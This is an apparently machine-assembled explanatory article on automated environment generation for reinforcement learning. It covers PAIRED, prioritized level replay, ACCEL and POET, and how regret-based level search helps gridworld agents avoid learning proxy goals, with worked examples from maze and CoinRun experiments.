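# Automated environment generation beyond gridworlds

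## How training environments are generated and selected automatically

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Automated environment generation uses software to create those environments. A generator produces many variants of a task, and in more elaborate systems another program keeps choosing the variants worth practising on, based on the agent's current performance. Researchers call this adaptive selection unsupervised environment design (UED). The original motive was practical, since developers struggle to specify training environments by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can describe the kinds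 of arrangement that might occur, but can hardly list every awkward one or decide how often each should appear in training. More recently, researchers have also had a safety motive, because searching over environments can reveal rare ones in which an agent turns out to have learned the wrong goal.

### A mouse in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze on a 13-by-13 grid, where some squares are walls. The agent is a mouse that tries to move up, down, left or right at each step and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps.

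The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next move from what it observes. Here a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights. The return is the total reward over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. These experiments use γ = 0.999, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on its *d*-th step gets a return of 0.999^(*d*−1). The return is about 0.99 for a 12-step route and 0 if the mouse never reaches the cheese.

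A level is one particular layout of walls, with one starting square and one place for the cheese. The level space is the set of all levels a generator can produce. Even this toy example has more than 10^54 levels, so an agent practises on only a tiny sample, and how that sample is chosen matters a great deal.

### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure how well agents handle levels they have not met before. A random seed determines each level, and the levels differ widely in layout and difficulty. The character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin, which is always at the far right and is the only source of reward.

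Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Run right" is a proxy goal because it calls for the same behaviour as "get the coin" in the training levels but not everywhere else. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy gives a worse result under the intended goal, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

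A replication shows that the coin had little influence on the agent's behaviour. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels. A scripted player that only moves and jumps rightwards picked it up in 55.50%, by bumping into it.

Training on a hundred thousand different levels did not help, because the coin's position never varied. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to find coins anywhere. In both cases, the researchers already knew what the proxy was and therefore what to vary, whereas automatic search is of interest for cases where nobody knows the proxy.

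### Random levels and hostile levels

The simplest generator, domain randomization, draws every training level from a fixed random distribution. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017) to train an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The idea was that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm. In the maze, domain randomization could mean, for example, putting a wall on each square with probability 25%, placing the mouse and the cheese on open squares, training on the result, and repeating with a new maze.

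The procedure does not adapt to what the agent can already do, and scattered blocks seldom form corridors. It also optimises average return across levels. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 levels out of 1,000, a mouse that always heads for that corner loses only about a thousandth of the achievable return, so training has very little to correct. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the general problem with six policies and five levels. One policy scores 75 on every level and never fails. The other five average 80, but each fails on at least one level. Maximising the average selects one of those five, however the levels are weighted.

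A natural approach is to add a designer, a component that looks for levels on which the agent does badly and is rewarded for lowering the agent's return. In a maze the lowest possible return is zero, and the surest way to get there is to wall off the cheese. Dennis and colleagues observed that such designers did produce mazes with unreachable goals. They also tried a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the designer could apply extra torque to the joints. Once they lifted the limits on the designer's strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

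Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the drift toward unsolvable levels in their cheese maze. Under most of the training distributions they tried, a designer that kept the levels with the lowest return ended up with about 80% of its stored levels unsolvable, compared with roughly 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

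### Regret

The remedy is to compare the agent with what was possible. Write *V*(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on θ is

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

that is, the best return any policy could get on the level minus the return this one gets.

A mouse has learned to run to the top-left corner and stay there. In one maze, the cheese is in that corner, 12 steps away. The best achievable return is 0.999^11 ≈ 0.989, and the mouse gets it, so its regret is 0. In another maze with the same walls, the cheese is 8 steps away in the opposite direction. The best achievable return is 0.999^7 ≈ 0.993, but the mouse gets 0, so its regret is 0.993. If the designer seals the cheese off, the best achievable return and the regret are both 0, so a designer that maximises regret gains nothing from impossible levels.

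Exact regret would also rank every solvable maze in which the mouse misses the cheese above every maze in which it reaches the cheese slowly. The best possible return in any maze solvable within 128 steps is at least 0.999^127, or about 0.88. Regret is therefore at least 0.88 when the mouse misses the cheese and at most 0.12 when it reaches the cheese, however indirect the route.

Training then becomes a two-player game in which the designer picks levels to make regret large and the agent adjusts its policy to make it small. At an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, the agent has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions made without known probabilities. Dennis and colleagues prove that every minimax regret policy succeeds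 on every solvable level if two conditions hold. The first is that returns fall into two bands, success and failure, with a gap between them wider than either band. The second is that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. The cheese maze meets the first condition, with successes between 0.88 and 1 and failures at 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related guarantee against proxy goals.

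These statements apply at an equilibrium, which two networks training against each other are not guaranteed to reach. The formula also uses the best achievable return, which a designer usually cannot know. Practical methods differ mainly in what they substitute for that return and where they get their levels.

### PAIRED: a gap between two agents

Dennis and colleagues' own method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), replaces the unknown optimum with a second agent. It trains three networks together, in a loop:

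1. The designer builds a maze, placing first the agent, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return serves as the regret estimate.
4. The designer and the antagonist receive this gap as their reward; the protagonist receives its negative.

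The designer gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, since both agents score zero, or for a maze that both solve equally well. Because quick solutions score slightly higher than slow ones, the gap between the agents' scores is widest on the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the difficulty rises gradually. On two mazes that people had designed as hard tests, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against a return-minimising designer and 0% on both for agents trained with domain randomization.

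The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents have learned to run to the corner, the gap between their returns is zero even on a maze whose true regret is 0.99, so the designer gets no reward for building similar mazes. By contrast, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that PAIRED settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist in a car-racing simulator. The designer also faces a hard learning problem because it makes dozens of placements before it receives any feedback on the result.

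### Prioritized level replay: remembering good levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses an ordinary random level generator instead of a learned designer. The method (PLR) records the levels that seem worth revisiting. At the start of each episode, it randomly chooses whether to try a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it scores the level, and levels with higher scores are more likely to be replayed.

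The original score is the average size of the prediction errors made by the agent's value network, which estimates the future return from each position. Errors are small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels it has no chance of solving, because the network predicts success or failure correctly. They are large on levels where the agent has only just begun to succeed.

The probability of replaying a given level mixes two distributions:

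*P* = (1 − ρ) · *P*(score) + ρ · *P*(staleness).

The score part depends on rank. By default, it makes the top level twice as likely to be chosen as the second and ten times as likely as the tenth, and a temperature setting strengthens or weakens this preference. The staleness part favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores describe an older version of the agent. PLR only needs seeds that can recreate levels, not control over the generator. It improved generalization to new levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games that includes CoinRun.

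PLR originally scored levels by prediction error, which is not the same as regret, and it had no theoretical guarantee. The 2021 work on replay-guided design provided one by scoring levels with an estimate of regret and by no longer training the agent on fresh random levels. Those levels served only as candidates for the buffer, the stored collection of high-scoring levels. In theory, this second change helps even though the agent trains on less data. If a share *p* of training comes from regret-maximising levels and the rest from random ones, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)(1 − *p*) of the optimum, where *B*⁻ and *B*⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, an even split gives a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, but the bound falls to zero when the agent trains only on regret-maximising levels (*p* = 1).

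The buffer makes the agent train more often on rare levels that expose a proxy goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner may turn up once in ten thousand draws, but an accurate regret score would keep it near the top of the buffer until the mouse had learned to solve it. However, the buffer can only contain levels that the generator has produced.

### ACCEL: editing the levels in the buffer

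As the level space grows and the agent improves, hardly any randomly drawn levels are both hard and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), which keeps the replay buffer and its regret estimates but adds mutation. Each time the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a handful of random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a block. It then lets the agent attempt the edited version without learning from it, and stores that version if the estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and eventually produced dense mazes with long solution paths. On mazes held back for testing, the mean solve rate across the middle half of the results was close to 100% for agents trained with ACCEL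 and below 80% for those trained with PLR, the next best method.

ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly under small edits, so that the neighbours of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too. A maze can violate this assumption, since a single extra block may seal off the cheese and reduce the regret from 0.99 to 0. This does little harm, because the algorithm tries the edited level, gives it a low score and drops it. The choice of edits is a more serious limit. If they change only the walls and the mouse's starting square, ACCEL can make more distinguishing levels from one it already has but can never make the first, so a person has to allow edits that move the cheese.

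### What gridworlds make easy

The main tests of PAIRED and ACCEL used gridworlds, largely for convenience. Grids take little compute to simulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on a single graphics processor in about 40 minutes with domain randomization, and in about 80 minutes with regret-based methods, which use extra attempts to score levels. Grids are also easy to edit, because flipping one square nearly always leaves a well-formed maze.

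Above all, simple gridworlds are easy to check. A standard shortest-path algorithm can determine whether the mouse can reach the cheese and in how many steps, which gives the best achievable return and hence the exact regret. This calculation quickly gets harder as the task becomes more complex. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the cheese with three keys and ten chests on a grid of the same size, they had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection to find the best return.

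Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) say in *No Regrets* that regret is intractable in all but the simplest tasks. In a simulated robot-navigation task, they scored levels by the agent's failure rate. This worked very well when they filtered out unsolvable levels, but poorly when they did not, because the unsolvable levels then ranked highest. They also warn that random generation may rarely produce a valid level when the space of possible levels is vast.

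The replay buffer itself also works beyond gridworlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies PLR's sampling rule to environments written as programs, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies it inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows each action. These richer environment spaces should also contain more situations in which a proxy goal and the intended goal call for different actions, which would give a search more of them to find. It is still unclear how well that search works when each attempt takes a lot of compute, a small edit can break a level, and no algorithm can certify that a level has a solution.

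## The gridworld experiments in which regret search exposed proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a designer that searches for high-regret levels can stop an agent from learning a proxy goal. They proved two theorems about which policies each training objective permits, then trained agents in three small grid environments where they knew the proxy in advance and could set how rarely training exposed it. Their results are the baseline for experiments in richer environments.

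### Distinguishing levels and the shift to deployment

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than *C* below the maximum achievable.

In the maze, every level with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing. In the earlier example, the cheese is 8 steps away in the other direction and the corner-running mouse has a regret of 0.993, so that level is *C*-distinguishing for any *C* below 0.993.

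If walls seal off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies. If the cheese blocks the only passage to the corner, the mouse can never reach the corner, because touching the cheese ends the episode. Every policy then scores equally under the proxy, but some policies miss the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeking mouse might run straight into the cheese.

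The theorems concern a rise in the share of *C*-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment, with the rest being non-distinguishing. The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1, so that the agent rarely meets levels that penalise the proxy during training but meets almost only such levels in deployment.

### Theorem 1: maximising average return permits the proxy

Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the theorems cover every policy that comes within a tolerance ε of the best value of the training objective. Write *V*(π, Λ) for the average true return of policy π over levels drawn from a distribution Λ, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and π* for a policy that is optimal on every level. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

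*V*(π*, Λ(train)) − *V*(π, Λ(train)) ≤ ε

and

*V*(π*, Λ(deploy)) − *V*(π, Λ(deploy)) > β*C*.

In words, a policy can look nearly perfect in training and still lose more than β*C* in deployment because it pursues the proxy.

The proof constructs such a policy. On each *C*-distinguishing level, π follows a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than *C* short, and on every other level it follows any proxy-optimal policy. By definition, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the full range of returns. These levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than *C* on a share β of levels.

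Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and β = 0.9. A mouse that misses reachable cheese always loses at least 0.88, so *C* can be 0.88. Out of 10,000 training mazes, 100 have reachable cheese outside the corner. The corner-running mouse fails on all 100, but its average loss is at most 0.01, so it passes. In deployment its average loss exceeds 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79. Raising α to 0.05 brings its training loss to at least 0.044 and rules it out. A mouse that ignores the cheese in two-fifths of the distinguishing mazes would still pass, since its average loss is at most 0.02.

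The theorem establishes only that training may end with a proxy-seeking policy. Whether it does depends on what neural networks learn most readily. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the proxy. They analysed an idealised Bayesian learner that favours policies with low regret but also favours simple ones. A simple policy 1 beats a more complex policy 2 with lower regret as long as

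λ₂ − λ₁ > (*n* / log *n*) · (*G*₁ − *G*₂),

where *n* is the number of attempts the learner has seen, *G* is a policy's average regret, and λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely training has to set the network's weights to produce it. With a complexity difference of 200 and a regret difference of 0.02, the simple policy stays ahead for about 117,000 attempts. Halve the regret difference and it stays ahead for about 248,000. Because the corner-running mouse loses at most α on average, rarer distinguishing levels should keep it in the lead for longer.

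Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a version of the maze without inner walls, with the cheese at a random square in 60% of levels and in the corner in the rest. The networks typically passed through two corner-seeking stages before they learned to go straight to the cheese. Average complexity estimates for the three stages were about 28, 126 and 329. It is still an open question how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

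### Theorem 2: minimax regret rules the proxy out

Under minimax regret, α no longer matters. The designer may choose any distribution over the whole level space, and Theorem 2 covers every policy π whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve. For such a policy,

*V*(π*, Λ) − *V*(π, Λ) ≤ ε

for every distribution Λ, including the one in deployment.

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole maze, which lets a single policy take the best route on every level. That policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, so its average regret is also at most ε. With ε = 0.02, a single maze with reachable cheese outside the corner rules out the corner-running mouse, whose regret on that maze is at least 0.88.

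If the designer always finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η, which is only slightly looser when η is small. However, a designer that can only produce mazes with the cheese in the corner finds a regret of 0 for the corner-running mouse. The true maximum is 1, on a maze where the mouse starts next to the cheese and runs away from it. η is then 1, so the bound rules out no policy.

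The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. For example, a level space might include two identical-looking rooms, with a reward behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other, and allow only one attempt. The best an agent can do is guess, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each room. A policy can then have a regret of up to 0.5 on levels where nothing is hidden and still count as minimax. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's regret is down to the unavoidable limit on all levels, the designer picks only levels where regret cannot fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined objective like the one Beukman and colleagues propose can address the problem. The problem does not arise in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments because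 their agents observe the full grid.

### Three environments with known proxies

Cheese in the Corner is the maze described earlier, and the other two environments share its grid size, random walls and 128-step limit.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
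| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish on separate random squares |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish forfeits the cheese. The agent receives the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids. The experimenters marked the dish's position in six of these grids and the cheese's in only one, which made the proxy easier to learn. In Keys and Chests, picking up every key makes sense while keys are scarce but wastes time when there are more keys than chests to open. The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate in this environment, because some layouts place all the keys along the best route.

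Each training level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α. The experimenters varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added runs at 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested the finished agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, which puts β close to 1. The training methods were domain randomization, the version of prioritized level replay (PLR) that trains only on replayed levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each agent learned from 200 million steps in one of the two cheese environments or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

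The experiments compared two regret estimators for PLR and ACCEL. Both subtract the agent's current average return on a level from a measure of the best return. The max-latest estimator uses the highest return earned on that level so far in training. The oracle-latest estimator uses the true best return, which an algorithm computes from the level's layout.

When the mouse that runs to the corner is in a maze with the cheese 8 steps away, oracle-latest immediately gives a regret of 0.993. Max-latest gives 0 until an attempt happens to reach the cheese. If that happens on the 40th step, the estimate jumps to about 0.96. Max-latest therefore works well where lucky successes are common. It needs no knowledge of the task, so it reflects what designers can do in practice, whereas oracle-latest simulates a better estimator than is usually available.

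### How rare distinguishing levels could become

The experimenters checked that the agents did well on ordinary levels and that those that failed on distinguishing levels still reached the corner or the dish. These checks ruled out poor maze-solving as the reason for the low scores on distinguishing levels.

Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, well above the 2% that was enough in CoinRun. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough, but that threshold depended on how many layers of the agent's observation showed the dish. With one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small α. Adding layers made it much more likely to learn the proxy but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

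In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at α = 0.01, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with oracle-latest succeeded in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR with max-latest was the least robust regret-based combination overall. In every setting except max-latest in Keys and Chests, the designer selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, which is consistent with Theorem 2.

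The training settings show how few distinguishing levels this took. Each round of training used 256 mazes and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps correspond to about 1.6 million mazes. At α = 0.00001, about 16 of them would be distinguishing. ACCEL drew roughly one batch of new mazes for each batch it replayed, so it too would have drawn about 16 distinguishing mazes in a whole run. It produced the rest by editing. With a simulator a thousand times slower, the same training time would cover only about 1,600 levels, most likely with no distinguishing ones among them. This suggests that the success at very small α depended on fast simulation as well as on the regret score.

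Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based selection. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps, which fits Theorem 1 if more training means a smaller tolerance ε. At lower values of α, domain randomization still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

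The experimenters tested one agent from each training setup on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the cheese's position. More advanced methods and higher values of α generally produced agents that collected the cheese in more positions, but some regret-based agents still failed in some of them.

One further experiment is encouraging for richer environments, where a generator is unlikely to cover every situation an agent will meet in deployment. The experimenters restricted the distinguishing generator to placing the cheese within a small square around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The regret-based designers still picked out these levels, and in some cases the agents learned to find the cheese across the whole maze. Domain randomization scored poorly for every size of square. The CoinRun replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* had a similar outcome,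 but the coin's position varied throughout training.

### Keys and Chests: when a wrong estimate does harm

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used the max-latest estimate of regret. It did well there with exact regret, so the estimate caused the poor performance.

Max-latest can detect that a higher return was possible only if an earlier attempt achieved it. In an ordinary level with ten chests, a mouse that holds a key has a fair chance of bumping into a chest. In a distinguishing level with three chests, the mouse rarely gets a high return by luck. Suppose the best route through such a level opens all three chests, for a return of nearly 3, but no attempt has opened more than one. Once the mouse reliably opens one chest, max-latest estimates its regret as near 0 when the true regret is close to 2, so the designer has no reason to keep the level.

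ACCEL seems to have made this error worse. If the score wrongly favours ordinary levels, the edited copies that ACCEL adds to its buffer will be mostly ordinary too. An algorithm that searches more widely is therefore safer only if its regret estimate is reasonably accurate on the distinguishing levels. Here the estimate was least accurate on those levels, because success by chance was rarest there.

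### Which edits can create distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, ACCEL applied 12 small edits to each replayed level, and none of them could switch a level from ordinary to distinguishing or back. In Cheese in the Corner, for instance, the cheese stayed where it was. To find out how much this mattered, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four kinds of editing:

- **Preserving:** all 12 edits leave the level's type unchanged, as in the main experiments.
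- **Resetting:** after 11 preserving edits, a final edit makes the level distinguishing with probability α and ordinary otherwise.
- **Mixed:** each of the 12 edits has a 1-in-12 chance of being a reset, so about 35% of edited levels go through no reset at all.
- **Unrestricted:** after 11 preserving edits, a final edit ignores α. It moves the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, flips a coin to decide which of the two objects is scarce.

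With α = 0.001, resetting turns about 999 of every 1,000 edited copies of a distinguishing level into ordinary levels, while preserving edits keep every copy distinguishing. Consistent with this, preserving edits worked better than resetting, and mixed editing fell in between.

At α = 0, the random generator never produced a distinguishing level, and only unrestricted editing could create one. Unrestricted editing filled the buffer with distinguishing levels under both regret estimators, so ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization.

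The final unrestricted edit always moves the cheese to a random square, which is seldom the corner, so nearly all the edited mazes were distinguishing before they were scored. The experimenters also knew that the position of the cheese was what mattered. The result shows that a designer with a suitable edit available can produce environments that its generator misses, but it gives little indication of whether regret could pick out the right kind of change from thousands of irrelevant ones.

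A rough calculation suggests that edits that move the cheese might not need to be common. If one small edit in 1,000 moved the cheese to a random square, a sequence of 12 edits would move it about 1.2% of the time. That is close to the share of distinguishing levels at which every regret-based method succeeded in Cheese in the Corner. The comparison assumes that the other edits leave the level playable and that the regret estimate works. Both conditions are easier to meet in a maze than in most richer environments.

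### Two assumptions that matter for scaling

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the search has identified them, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal or can recognise such a level. The generator therefore has to be able to produce distinguishing levels, and they point to simulators and learned world models as ways to create a very wide range of situations. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, regret cannot help, because an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret on all of them. Similarly, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention having the agent detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask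 an expert what to do.

They also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is trivially true in their mazes, because the program gives a reward when the mouse and the cheese occupy the same square. But suppose a programmer had only seen mazes with the cheese in the corner and had written a reward for reaching the corner. On the ordinary levels, this reward would be indistinguishable from one for reaching the cheese. When the designer moved the cheese, a mouse that ran to the corner would still collect full reward and show zero regret, while a mouse that went for the cheese would show high regret. The search would then train the agent towards the proxy.

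Widening the level space makes one of these assumptions more likely to hold and the other less likely. A generator that can produce more unusual situations is more likely to include distinguishing levels, but those are also the situations that the author of a reward function is least likely to have thought about. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there.

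### The missing test outside gridworlds

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test outside gridworlds. The closest follow-up work still uses small mazes and examines what agents learn from a fixed training distribution. Neither the experiments by Elliott and colleagues nor those in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) use a regret-based designer. Brown and Young trained agents to find coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects.

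Brown and Young offer some guidance about which proxies to look for. Their agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced those choices more than colour did. Agents trained on one target and then on another also stayed somewhat attracted to features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the same holds for proxy goals, introducing levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal late in training may not fully remove what an agent has already learned.

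A modest first step beyond gridworlds looks feasible in CoinRun, which has a known proxy goal and an adjustable coin position, and where PLR already runs. An experimenter could vary the share of levels with a displaced coin, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, and compare replay with domain randomization. The exact best return would be much harder to compute than in a maze, so the results would depend largely on a sampled estimate of the kind that failed in Keys and Chests.

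## POET: obstacle courses that evolve together with the agents that cross them

Researchers were evolving environments outside gridworlds before regret-based selection existed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced an algorithm that, in a single run, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains agents to cross them. They wanted an open-ended process that keeps producing new problems and solutions without a fixed endpoint, rather than a way to find proxy goals. Like any designer working in a physics simulator, they had to make levels that were hard, solvable and different from the earlier ones.

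### The walker and its courses

The robot is a two-dimensional figure with a hull and two legs. A small neural network controls the motors at its hips and knees. The network receives 24 numbers: ten distances from rangefinders, plus readings such as joint positions, speeds and whether each foot touches the ground. An attempt ends when the robot falls, reaches the right-hand end of the course or uses up 2,000 time steps. The reward at each step is

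130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque),

or −100 if the robot falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with a total score of at least 230, which takes a reasonably efficient walk.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed determines the exact obstacles within these ranges, and POET stores the seed, so each course is one concrete level. To mutate a course, POET raises or lowers some of the numbers and picks a new seed. For example, the range of stump heights is initially 0 to 0.4, and its limits move in steps of 0.2.

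### How POET works

POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a course and the agent that trains on it. The list starts with flat ground and an untrained network. In the main experiments it held up to 20 pairs. The algorithm repeats three operations, performing the first and third only at set intervals:

1. It makes new courses. A course can reproduce once its agent scores at least 200 on it. POET creates up to 512 mutated children, tries a copy of the parent's agent on each, and keeps only the children on which that copy scores between 50 and 300. It admits a few of the most novel ones and removes the oldest pairs if the list is full.
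2. It trains every agent a little further on its own course.
3. It tests whether agents from other courses do better on a course than the agent already there, and replaces that agent with a copy of the best one if so.

The rule about scores between 50 and 300 is POET's minimal criterion, the test a new course must pass to survive. Earlier work on evolving mazes used a stricter criterion and kept a maze only if some current agent could solve it. POET also accepts courses that its agents cannot solve yet, as long as an agent makes some progress. A fall subtracts 100 points, so an agent that falls must first have earned at least 150, roughly half the score for a full crossing.

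POET measures a course's novelty as the average distance between its list of numbers and those of the five most similar courses, current or past.

For training, POET uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the total score of each attempt. It makes 512 copies of the agent's network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and lets every copy attempt the course. It then adds

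α · (1 / *n*σ) · Σ *E*(θ + σε_*i*) · ε_*i*

to the weights θ. Here *n* is the number of copies, ε_*i* is the noise for copy *i*, σ sets the size of the noise, *E* is the score and α is the learning rate. Suppose a network had a single weight, and raising it slightly gave a score of 120 while lowering it by the same amount gave 80. The higher score counts for more in the sum, so the weight goes up.

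### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They trained new agents on each from scratch, using evolution strategies alone. The best scores in five runs per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The agents walked forward and then froze in front of an obstacle. One of them lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

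An agent that freezes keeps the few points it has earned and avoids the penalty for falling. These agents already failed on the courses they trained on, so freezing is not goal misgeneralization, even though it may look like a proxy goal of staying upright.

A second comparison tested whether POET's success came only from practising on easier courses first. For each target course, a direct-path curriculum started with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards the target. The agent moved on whenever it scored 200, and it had as much training as POET had spent on the target and the courses it evolved from. Targets were classed by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. These values are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those in the standard hard version of the simulator. Agents trained on the curriculum often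 solved targets that met one threshold, but they fell short on those that met two or three.

All the targets were courses that POET had already solved. The comparison therefore shows that POET can solve courses that training aimed directly at them fails to solve, but it doesn't show that POET would reach a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee this. Someone who suspected that an agent had a particular proxy goal could not rely on POET to produce a course that would expose it.

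### What transfer contributes

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a new version of the course with small stumps and began training a copy of the agent there. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster walk and reached a score of 349. An agent that kept the original crouching gait reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

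The crouching agent had already solved its course by POET's standard, and only transferring in another agent showed that at least 40 more points were possible. Transfer tests therefore give a lower bound on regret, much as the antagonist does in PAIRED.

About half of the tests led to a replacement. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three times with transfer switched off, it solved no course that met all three difficulty thresholds.

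### Enhanced POET: freer terrain and a new measure of novelty

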